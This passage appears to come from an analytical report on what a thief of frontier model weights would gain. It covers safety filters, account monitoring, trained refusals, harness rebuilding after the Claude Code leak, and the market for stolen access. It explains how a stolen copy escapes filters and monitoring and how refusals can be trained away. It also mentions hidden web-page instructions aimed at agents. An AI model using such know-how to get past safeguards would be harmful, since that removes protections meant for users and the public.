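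The rules also differ between models. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Opus 5 has cybersecurity filters, but answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

Anthropic's apps pass a flagged request to a less capable model, but the API by default only blocks it. For Fable 5, the API returns the category of reason for the refusal, and the customer can set up a retry with another model, either in their own software or on Anthropic's servers.

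### Monitoring accounts and checking identities

A filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss misuse that is visible only across many, so developers also monitor accounts. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them.

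Monitoring requires records of what customers do. After Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days to deal with malicious activity, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the September release brought new privacy protections for business users. The June rule may therefore have changed.

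Identity checks let a developer relax the filters for some customers. Organisations that do biomedical or security research can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos through two verification programmes. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some API customers to verify their organisation with a government-issued ID before using certain advanced models.

None of this works on a stolen copy. A thief who runs the weights on their own hardware has no account to ban, and the developer receives no record of the requests.

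### When stolen weights can do more than the product

On most tasks, a thief of the weights can hope at best to match the full product. The stolen weights can do more than the product on tasks that the model is capable of but the product deliberately blocks.

ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives scores of 78% for Mythos 5 and 40% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but its filters pass cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable users get roughly the lower score. With *S* = 78 and *P* = 40, the recovered share is 195%. If the thief's earlier model also scored 40%, the recovered gain is undefined, because the product offers no gain over that model and the formula divides by zero.

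A thief of Mythos 5.1's weights wouldn't need Anthropic's own harness to produce complete attacks on ExploitBench. Anthropic tested the model with the safety filters off, using the simple harness that the benchmark's creators provide for every model, and it produced complete attacks in 222 of 410 runs.

Stolen weights would mainly benefit people who would fail the vetting for Mythos, by giving them abilities that filters block in Fable, the public product. A vetted organisation with access to Mythos can already use those abilities, so the weights would offer it little more.

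Anthropic wrote that a highly capable, determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritising such access. Anthropic counts security against weight theft among its protections, alongside the classifiers.

Some lawful users would also benefit from the missing filters. A toxicologist or someone checking compiled programs for flaws would no longer have legitimate requests caught in the safety margin. A rival AI company could use the stolen weights for frontier AI development, such as building pretraining systems, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Fable 5's classifiers react to both kinds of work, but they would be missing from the stolen copy.

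### Refusals that remain in the weights

A model still refuses some requests after its filters are removed, because developers train refusals into the weights. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models.

Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version during training, without these safeguards, to test what the model could do if misused. This version has different weights, so someone who stole the released model would not have it. But Anthropic expected the helpful-only and final versions of Mythos 5 to have broadly similar abilities in biology and chemistry. Training a model to refuse requests limits what it will do but leaves the knowledge in its weights. Trained refusals are also less secure than filters on a developer's servers, because anyone who has the weights can alter the refusals.

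The instructions in a system prompt are weaker still. A rule against quoting song lyrics that exists only in the prompt disappears when the thief leaves the prompt out, but some of its effect will remain if Anthropic has also trained the rule into the model.

### Filters a thief would have to replace

A thief who is the only user loses little by lacking these components, except for the filters that protect the user. For example, a web page can contain hidden instructions meant to make an agent send out private files, and Anthropic has described classifiers that scan outside content for such instructions. The thief's agent would lack these classifiers. It would still have some protection from the weights, since Mythos 5.1 resisted these attacks better than any earlier Claude model on one external benchmark.

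Someone who offered the stolen model to the public would also need to filter other people's requests. Without filters, the service could produce illegal content or help its customers commit crimes, and payment companies and app stores might refuse to deal with it.

A thief could replace ordinary moderation filters with free models. Meta has released several versions of Llama Guard, which sorts requests and answers into categories such as violence and hate. Google has released ShieldGemma, and OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies text under a written policy supplied by its operator. A thief could also train a probe, a small classifier that runs on the stolen model's activations, which ordinary API customers can't see.

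These replacements would probably be worse than the developer's filters at stopping determined misuse, because the thief would lack the developer's collection of attacks and experience with millions of real conversations. That may not matter much to a business that only wants to block obvious abuse.

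## How hard the missing software is to rebuild

A thief of the weights could replace basic moderation filters with free models, but would still need a harness. An accident showed how fast outsiders can build one. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of its native harness, Claude Code. This was the reverse of a weight theft, because it exposed the software around the model but not the model.

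### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a service programmers use to download software. A release should contain only the finished program, which is hard for people to read, but one release exposed the original code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. It blamed human error in packaging, not a security breach, and promised measures to prevent a repeat. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, and Anthropic withdrew the software and took down the public code. The 2026 code kept circulating, so Barbaste and colleagues could read it for their July study.

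Nolan quotes Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, who warned that the code could reveal how Anthropic deploys its models and help attackers get around safeguards. Someone who also had Claude's weights could have used the code to look up the tools and edit formats that Claude normally uses.

### The claw-code rewrite

A developer known on GitHub as instructkr began publishing a rewrite called claw-code on the day of the leak. According to instructkr's *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, 50,000 GitHub users had starred the project within two hours, and a version in the programming language Rust was already under way. AI agents did much of the programming. UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, a later version of the project's page, credits oh-my-codex, an add-on for OpenAI's Codex, so OpenAI's harness helped to copy another developer's.

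By 3 April, the Rust version had 48,599 lines, according to claw-code's *Parity Status* (2026). That was three days' work and about a tenth the length of the leaked code.

On 1 April, the project's own *PARITY Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the rewrite with the leaked source and described a solid core, with a working agent loop, a connection to the model and about 19 tools. The rewrite had no plugins. It read users' settings for hooks, small programs that run before or after a tool call, but never ran the hooks. It also lacked Claude Code's more elaborate way of running several tools at once and cancelling some when necessary.

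Two days later, claw-code had 40 tools, close to the 43 in Claude Code, but several were approximations. The tool for asking the user a question did not yet display the question, and the scheduling tools listed jobs but had no scheduler to run them. Claw-code also did not yet shorten long outputs, match Claude Code's compaction or count tokens accurately. Its main version handled shell commands in one module, compared with 18 in Claude Code.

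The project's records are inconsistent about how complete it was. The notes of 3 April list the new command checks as merged in one place and unfinished in another, while a claw-code commit (2026) from the same day marks all nine as done.

claw-code's own tests cannot show how well it works. They consist of ten scripted scenarios in which an imitation model sends prepared replies. They check, for example, that the program reads a file or refuses a forbidden edit, but not how many real tasks a model can complete with it. None of these notes compares claw-code with Claude Code on real tasks. Liu and Han found almost no difference between Claude Code and a 100-line loop on software repairs, so even an unfinished copy might have scored about as well on that kind of work.

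The leak let users of claw-code run a copy of the harness, but they still need a paid key from Anthropic to run Claude, or from OpenAI or another provider to run a different model.

### Harnesses that need no theft

OpenAI, Google and Mistral have developed native harnesses in the open: Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. A thief could download one and connect the stolen model to it. Alibaba legally adapted Gemini CLI for its own models and called the result Qwen Code. Anthropic hasn't open-sourced Claude Code, but it sells access to the same tools, loop and context management as a software library, the Claude Agent SDK.

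An open-source harness isn't always complete, however. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI now sends Codex the instructions and tool settings for each model from a server. The source code alone would lack the latest versions. A thief with an ordinary OpenAI account could probably run Codex and record what the server sends.

Writing a new loop is also easy. The teams behind the eleven harnesses in the study all wrote their own loops rather than use a general-purpose agent library such as LangChain. The study ends with a harness of about 90 lines of Python, which has four tools, limits on turns and cost, and compaction once the history reaches an estimated 120,000 tokens. Barbaste and colleagues suspect that a frontier model would do as well in it as in mini-SWE-agent, but they did not test this, and they call the code illustrative.

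As printed, the 90-line harness would need three repairs. The code that connects it to a model is only an outline. The model receives each tool's name but no description of the tool's input. Compaction deletes the user's original request, so the agent could lose track of its task if the summary left the request out. A current coding model could probably make all three repairs in minutes.

### How fast developers copy each other

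Barbaste and colleagues had examined eight of the harnesses in April 2026, and they compared those versions with the July ones. In those three months, Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hook events word for word and added a program that imports users' Claude Code sessions. OpenHands adopted Claude Code's plugin format. In April, two of the four harnesses from model developers had a planning mode, in which the agent can read files but not change them, and by July all four had one.

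The researchers conclude that a distinctive feature now stays distinctive for only weeks. Some of their counts exaggerate how fast features spread, because three harnesses joined the study in July. For example, the number of harnesses with checkpoints, which let a user restore files to an earlier state, rose from one to three. But the two additions, OpenCode and Hermes, were new to the study and may already have had checkpoints in April. The examples from Codex and OpenHands don't have this problem, because both were in the study from the start.

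Codex also nearly doubled in size that quarter, from 621,000 lines. A thief working alone could not write that much code but could download it.

### How an AI agent improves a harness

A thief may also be able to leave the work to the stolen model. Agentic Harness Engineering, the method that Lin and colleagues used to improve their minimal harness, repeats these steps:

1. The current harness runs every test task twice.
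2. The program compares the results with the predictions that an editing agent made in the previous round, and undoes edits that did not work.
3. A second agent reads the logs and writes a report on each task, including the cause of any failure.
4. The editing agent changes the harness's files. For each change it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
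5. The program saves the new version and starts the next round. After the last round, it keeps the version with the best score.

For example, if attempts often fail because the model stops too early, the editing agent can add code that makes the model check its work once more. To prevent cheating, the editing agent cannot change the tests, switch to another model or increase the amount of reasoning.

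GPT-5.4 did all the jobs, from attempting the tasks to editing the harness. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and, at two attempts per task, involved about 1,780 attempts. Lin and colleagues give no cost in dollars. If each attempt used 526,000 tokens, the original harness's average on SWE-bench Verified, the attempts alone used close to a billion.

The editing agent predicted improvements much better than damage. About 34% of the tasks it predicted would improve did, roughly five times the rate expected from random guessing. But it predicted only 11% of the tasks that got worse, so the program has to test every edit.

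*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search with less structure. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, received a folder with the code, scores and full logs of every earlier attempt at a harness, and chose what to read and what to change. A typical search tested about 60 harnesses and took a few hours.

Both teams used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2:

| Search method and model | Starting harness | After the search | Developer's native harness |
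|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Harness Engineering, GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 77.0% | 71.9% (Codex) |
| Meta-Harness, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% | 58.0% (Claude Code) |
| Meta-Harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7% | 37.6% | 27.5% (Claude Code) |

The starting harnesses were already close to the native ones or better. Lin and colleagues started with only a command line and were 2.2 points behind Codex. Lee and colleagues started from two open harnesses, and the table shows the better one, Terminus-KIRA. Their search added 1.7 points with Opus 4.6, or one and a half tasks out of 89, which could easily be chance.

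Barbaste and colleagues misquote a result from Lin and colleagues' Agentic Harness Engineering, which makes the method look more general than it is. They report that it reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified after starting with only a command line. In Lin and colleagues' results, 71.9% is Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2, and the improved harness barely beat the original on SWE-bench Verified.

The improved harness also helped other models on the same tasks, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 10.1 points and Qwen3.6-Plus's by 6.3. A thief could therefore develop a harness with an open-weight model before stealing anything, although a stronger stolen model might gain less from it.

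### Better harness or more attempts

Both searches scored their harnesses on the same tasks they had learned from and kept the best of many versions, so the gains are probably overstated. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the first method with simpler ways of using five attempts per task, on a repaired version of the benchmark. The results are averages across Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any attempt passes its tests.

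| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Five rounds of improving one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Five attempts, with the harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Improving one harness for all tasks was the least effective way to use five attempts, with or without tests. Its 79.0% came mostly from having five chances at each task. Single attempts in that experiment succeeded 69.7% of the time on average, only 2.1 points more than in the original harness.

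The researchers then tuned a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after tuning. With only 34 test tasks, a gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed, but one as large as Lin and colleagues' 7.3 points would probably have shown up.

Wang and colleagues tested a reduced version of the method, with five rounds instead of ten, one attempt per task, and no agent to look up ideas in public harnesses. They removed that agent to measure only what the method learned from its own failures. A thief would have no reason to remove it, and might get somewhat better results with the full method.

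Rewriting the harness helped much more in ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. Wang and colleagues started with VISTA, a harness built for these games, but switched off its memory. Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 out of 100 with this harness, 59.3 when it could write its own memory notes during the game, and 77.5 when it could also write new tools. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, Terra scored 11.8 with the fixed harness and 100 after writing its own tools.

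Models also improved on their developers' own harnesses in five long strategy and adventure games. Over 12 hours, Opus 4.8 scored an average of 48.3 in Claude Code and 54.7 when it could modify the harness as it played. GPT-5.4's average rose from 45.9 in Codex to 49.8 when it could modify the harness, although it did slightly worse in two of the games.

### What a stolen model could build for itself

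A stolen frontier model could almost certainly write its own harness. Lee and colleagues believe their kind of search became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026, and the best models have improved since. The thief would need a harness to start with, but mini-SWE-agent would be enough.

The model would have more trouble telling whether its changes helped. In Wang and colleagues' experiment without tests, GPT-5.4 had to judge its own attempts, and its edits lowered its score from 75.3% to 69.7%. Games give the agent a score as it plays, which probably explains part of the better results on games. For work such as legal research or presentations, a thief would have to write tests first.

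Detailed logs also help. In a text-classification experiment, Lee and colleagues found that the median harness from their search scored 50.0% when the agent could read full logs. The median was about 35% when the agent saw only earlier code and scores, and adding summaries hardly changed it. A thief can produce such logs by running the stolen model, but they will cover only the tasks the thief has thought to try.

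### Parts that take longer

The times below are rough estimates for a small team that uses AI agents, extrapolated from these cases:

| Part | Time to build | What a thief could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Loop, prompts and basic tools | Hours | mini-SWE-agent |
| Dozens of tools, plugins and settings | Days to weeks | Codex or Gemini CLI |
| Permissions and sandboxing for other people's computers | Weeks to months | Codex's sandbox |
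| Recovery from unusual failures | Months, as failures turn up | Fixes in open-source harnesses |
| Tests for many kinds of work | Months | Public benchmarks |
| Records of real use | As long as it takes to attract users | Almost nothing |

Permissions and sandboxing take a lot of code because the agent runs on computers that hold people's files. Barbaste and colleagues count a sandbox like Codex's among the parts of a harness that take the most work to write. In its first days, by contrast, claw-code's default permission mode was apparently "danger-full-access".

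A thief working alone can avoid most of this work by running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted if something goes wrong. Hermes and OpenCode, two large and popular harnesses, don't include an operating-system sandbox by default. Missing safety software would therefore mainly be a problem for a thief who offers the agent to other people.

Recovering from failures depends partly on having a good model. According to Barbaste and colleagues, neither Claude Code nor Codex automatically detects when an agent is stuck repeating itself, while OpenHands checks for five such patterns. They advise new developers to add only a few simple limits, which take about a dozen lines of code. Discovering rare faults is slower. For example, OpenCode could not download a search program on machines without internet access. Open-source projects publish many of their fixes, so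 a thief would not have to discover every fault again.

Private tests and usage records are the hardest to replace, because they come from knowing what people ask for and where the product fails. Mistral, for example, compares versions of Vibe's system prompt on live users. A thief without users cannot run that comparison and could only guess which public benchmark resembles real users' work.

One result on Terminal-Bench 2 suggests that private work on a harness can still raise scores. An agent called ForgeCode scored 81.8% with Opus 4.6, which was 5.4 points higher than Meta-Harness. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce this result from ForgeCode's public code and suspect that it depended on unpublished components. It is unclear what those components were or whether they would help outside this benchmark.

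### Why developers give harnesses away

OpenAI's free release of the Codex code suggests that it sees its advantage over rivals elsewhere, most likely in its models. But the release can make business sense even if the harness improves results considerably, because Codex helps to sell those models. Each step of its loop calls a model that the customer pays for.

Some developers keep their harnesses' source code closed. Anthropic does this with Claude Code, and xAI released Grok Build only as a finished program. In May 2026, Google announced Antigravity CLI, a closed-source successor to its open-source Gemini CLI, and in June it ended Gemini CLI's service for ordinary consumers. These decisions are some evidence that the companies think their harnesses have commercial value, although closed code can also make it easier to control prices and prevent misuse.

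In June 2026, SpaceX announced that it would pay $60 billion for Cursor, a coding product best known for running other companies' models. Free harnesses are available and models can write new ones, so the code alone can hardly explain that price. SpaceX was also buying a business with customers who use the product every day.

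## Users, data and distribution outside the weights

A theory from the 1980s helps explain why a product company such as Cursor can be worth far more than its code. It describes what else a company needs to profit from an invention, and when those other things matter more than the invention.

### Why inventors often lose the profit

The economist David Teece asked why companies that invent something often earn little from it. In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), he argued that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets. These are the other things a company needs to sell it, such as factories, sales staff and repair services.

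Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* describes how EMI, a British company, lost the market for the CAT scanner, which it had invented. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use such a complicated machine, and EMI could not easily provide either. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service. They copied the scanner's essential features, and by 1978 Technicare had taken the lead from EMI. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover. New US rules on expensive hospital equipment had also hurt EMI by shrinking the market.

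The theory applies when protection is "loose", meaning that law and secrecy do little to stop imitators. Protection is "tight" for Coca-Cola's syrup formula, because the company can sell the drink without revealing the recipe. Developers of closed models have similar protection, since they sell answers and keep the weights on their own servers. A theft gives the thief access to the weights, but everyone else still lacks access unless the thief publishes them.

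Teece also distinguishes assets by how closely they depend on the invention. Anyone can buy generic assets, such as the ordinary machines that make running shoes. Cospecialised assets and the invention need each other, as with Mazda's rotary engine and the workshops that could repair it. The graphics processors that run a model are fairly generic, although expensive. Most of what ties customers to an assistant is harder to buy:

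| Asset | What it gives the developer | What a thief could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Users and brand | Subscriptions, and an audience for every new feature | Start a service under another name |
| Stored memories | An assistant that already knows each user's circumstances | Ask users to export their own |
| Feedback data | Evidence of where the model fails, for training the next one | Collect it from the thief's own use |
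| Business contracts | Regular income, with agreed terms on confidentiality and liability | Very little |
| Integrations | A place inside the office and programming software that people already use | Connect accounts that the thief controls |
| Legal standing | Access to courts, cloud companies and payment services | Operate where the developer cannot enforce its rights |

Stored memories are ordinary text, so they work with any capable model. They tie a user to the product rather than to the weights. When the developer replaces the model, the user's memories remain, but a perfect copy of the old model running elsewhere does not include them.

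If the developer used people's ratings and corrections in post-training, the stolen weights already reflect that feedback. The thief misses only the feedback that arrives after the theft, which matters mainly for building a successor.

EMI's imitators owned the complementary assets that EMI lacked. The leading AI developers have both the invention and the customers, so a thief with no customers would be in EMI's position, with excellent technology and no good way to sell it. The theory suggests that a thief who already had customers, such as a phone maker or the owner of a popular chat app, would be a more serious commercial rival to the developer. Such a company would also have more to lose if someone discovered the theft.

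### What buyers paid for Cursor, Manus and Windsurf

Several buyers have paid billions for companies that relied largely on other firms' models, and those prices give some idea of what users, data and distribution are worth.

| Company | Buyer | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | OpenAI | Reportedly $3 billion | Collapsed in July 2025 |
| Windsurf | Google | About $2.4 billion | Licence to the technology, plus some staff |
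| Windsurf | Cognition | Undisclosed | Bought the rest of the company |
| Manus | Meta | About $2 billion | Completed in December 2025, later reversed |
| Cursor | SpaceX | $60 billion in stock | Completed in August 2026 |

Cursor's users could switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and others, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX acquires AI unicorn Cursor in $60 billion deal*. Cursor had also trained some coding models itself. In April 2026 it began developing models with SpaceX, which said it would either pay $10 billion for the collaboration or buy the company by the end of the year. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cursor had previously been seeking investment at a valuation of more than $50 billion. If so, SpaceX's price was not far above the valuation Cursor had sought from other investors. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition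 at $60 billion implied value* that the merger took effect on 14 August.

SpaceX got much more than a harness when it bought Cursor. The Free Press Journal describes Cursor as a source of data and a foothold among business customers. The Decoder points to Cursor's staff, because SpaceX's AI division, xAI, had lost dozens of engineers and people who prepared training data. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* found agreements in the merger filing that companies commonly use to keep important employees after a takeover. SpaceX paid the $60 billion price in its own highly valued shares, which amounted to about 2.4% of the company at a market value of $2.5 trillion. A buyer paying cash might have offered less.

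The Windsurf deals separated some of these assets. Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to hire the chief executive and some of the researchers of Windsurf, another coding product, and to license its technology, without buying the company. Days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the product, the brand and the remaining business, which it said had more than 350 corporate customers and annual recurring revenue of $82 million. Google presumably left those customers behind because it already had plenty of its own, so the staff and technology were worth a great deal to at least one buyer without them.

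Windsurf's history also shows how vulnerable a product company is without its own frontier model. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice. Such a company has users and a harness but depends on a competitor for the model. If it were willing to commit a crime, it could use stolen weights to fill that gap.

### How Beijing reversed the Manus purchase

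Manus makes an agent that browses the web and writes reports, which first ran on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December 2025, for about $2 billion according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Manus's founders had started the company in China before it moved to Singapore. On 27 April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission blocked the deal and ordered the companies to undo it.

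Manus's separation from Meta also affected users' data. In August, Manus announced that it would delete the data certain users had generated since Meta bought the company, and gave them until 23 August to save copies. It cited regulatory requirements in parts of the world but did not name them, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). A company's hold on user data is less secure than its hold on code, because a regulator can decide who may keep the data.

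Manus nevertheless became more valuable. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites a June report that annualised revenue had risen to about $500 million, from $100 million when Meta bought it. In October, Manus raised more than US$500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion. Meta had paid about 20 times annualised revenue, while the October investors paid about 8 times the June figure. The multiple fell even though the company was growing quickly, so neither multiple is a reliable way to price a product company.

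Manus had just released a new version with a new harness. Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, reports that the company promised 23.2% lower token use on some tasks and more than 28% faster processing. Lower costs can justify work on a harness even if the harness doesn't help the model solve more tasks. When Meta had to give up Manus, which it had bought, it lost the business but could replace the software, and it developed its own agent app, Muse.

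These deals show that a company can be worth billions without a leading model of its own. They don't show how much of each price was for the harness, the customers, the data or the staff, or how well a model would work without the product.

### Why customers left cheaper open models unused

Open-weight models allow a more direct test of what weights are worth without a developer's other assets. A company that hosts one is in nearly the same position as a thief who has the weights and hardware, except that the company operates legally.

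*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Between May and September 2025, open models accounted for about 21% of its tokens and about 4% of its revenue. Weighted by use, they cost roughly a sixth as much as closed models and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions.

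In the week of 14 September, closed models from the leading developers took in $4.2 million on the platform, while open models took in $142,000, split among their hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. With so many sellers of the same weights, prices fall toward the cost of running the model, and hosts earn little.

Some customers paid more for a model that did worse on tests. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00. Yet GPT-4.1 had far more use. Nagle and Yue looked for the same pattern across models with this equation:

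log(tokens) = *β*ₚ log(price) + *β*ᵦ(benchmark scores) + *β*ₒ(open) + *ε*

The coefficient *β*ₒ measures how much less people use an open model than a closed one with the same price and scores. The estimates ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since *e*^−1.0 is 0.37 and *e*^−2.1 is 0.12, open models had 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones. The difference was not statistically significant in versions of the equation that let the effect of openness vary with a model's test scores.

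The researchers estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to an open model whenever one was both better and cheaper. The figure is rough because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Its data also exclude chatbot subscriptions and models that companies run on their own computers.

Nagle and Yue list possible reasons for the low use of open models but could not measure them separately. Several of those reasons would affect a stolen model differently:

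| Possible reason | Would it hold back a stolen closed model? |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks miss qualities in which closed models are better | No, the copy has the same qualities |
| Customers have fitted their prompts and software to one model | Hardly, because it is the same model |
| Established companies offer legal recourse | Yes |
| Managers prefer a well-known supplier | Yes |
| Customers worry about where their data goes | Yes, probably more than for an open model |

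The first reason may be important, because Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* suggests that public benchmarks miss many of the most impressive improvements in frontier models. If customers chose closed models because they really were better, the 2025 figures are weak evidence about the effect of brands or contracts, and a thief would have the quality customers were paying for.

### How open models gained ground on OpenRouter

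The pattern of 2025 did not last. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports a later OpenRouter snapshot in which open-weight models processed 69.1% of the tokens that could be attributed to either group. If open models still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, they would account for roughly a quarter of the revenue. The same calculation gives 3.9% for 2025, close to the 4% that Nagle and Yue found. The later figure is approximate because the price gap has probably changed since 2025.

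Software developers who can change models by editing one setting evidently don't stay with a brand for long. But OpenRouter attracts the customers most willing to switch, and a few applications that use very many tokens could shift its usage totals. Someone with years of memories stored in a chat app, or a bank with a negotiated contract, would find it harder to leave.

Wide use of a model also doesn't guarantee its owner much profit. Interconnects predicts that open models will create more value overall than the closed laboratories do, but that many companies will share the revenue. By Teece's reasoning, once anyone can run the weights, the profit shifts to companies that own something else customers need.

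### Whether a thief could sell access

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post he calls hastily written, that a thief would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model. He writes that even a state such as Russia has too few processors and too little scale to match OpenAI's prices. He allows one exception, an unreleased model that offers excellent performance for its price, but he expects the developer would then release its own best model and win on cost.

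Higher computing costs would not necessarily stop a thief from undercutting the developer. In a hypothetical example, the developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $2 on computing, while the thief spends $4. The thief has no training costs to recover, so it could charge $8. The developer could drive the thief out by charging $3, which is below the thief's costs, but it would lose 70% of its revenue from every existing customer. If the thief had taken only 1% of the market, the developer would do better to keep its price and sue. Many companies also host open models at low prices without OpenAI's scale.

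Trust and law would be bigger obstacles. A business that sends confidential files to an assistant wants a contract with a company it can sue. Under US trade-secret law, a cloud company that knowingly ran the stolen weights could itself be liable. A thief who hid the model's origin could not advertise it as a famous frontier model at a lower price, which would be its main selling point.

Hiding the model's origin might not work anyway. Banerjee describes a test in which the developer trains a model to give a particular response to a secret passphrase. If a suspicious service appears, the developer enters the passphrase and checks for that response. A thief could try to train the response away, but would have to do so without knowing the passphrase.

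A thief could sell the weights instead of access to them. Banerjee thinks another state might pay $100 million or more, although he doubts that the weights are worth that much if open models are only a few months behind. Nagle and Yue's figures support his doubt: on GPQA, open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model in the first half of 2024 and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. A buyer who mainly wanted a better general assistant could therefore wait for an open model to catch up.

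### Private use needs no customers

None of this protects a developer from a thief who wants to use the model rather than sell it. An intelligence agency that runs stolen weights to search intercepted messages, or a criminal group that uses them to find flaws in other people's software, doesn't need subscribers or a brand. It has its own files to connect, and it would not ask a court to enforce its contracts. The developer can't use the passphrase test either, because it has no way to type the passphrase into the thief's system.

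Banerjee himself lists such uses among the real reasons to steal weights. Attackers could train away the refusals and then use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. A country behind in AI could steal a model that its developer uses only internally and use it for AI research. In his hypothetical, a model that makes research five times as fast would help that country catch up, even if nobody outside the laboratory ever used it.

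A small team using stolen weights privately may need only enough hardware for its own work, far less than a public service that has to answer millions of people at once. The team would still lack the developer's later models and the user feedback that goes into them, so the stolen model's advantage over freely available models would shrink. That may happen too late to protect victims, since an attacker could use the model to break into a network in the first week.

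Many companies that appear lawful would fall between these cases. A software firm could secretly use a stolen model to write the programs it sells to its existing customers. It would profit without offering the model to anyone, and its customers would have no reason to ask which model wrote the code.

### Agents on China's draft export list

The Chinese government seems to regard agent technology as worth protecting in its own right. It blocked the sale of Manus on national security grounds, even though Manus's product depended on other companies' models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft includes technologies for agents and computing clusters as well as for models.

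This is only weak evidence that such technology is hard to copy. A government may control a technology because it is valuable, to keep skilled people at home, or to have something to bargain with. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, so it would not restrict the export of free harnesses.
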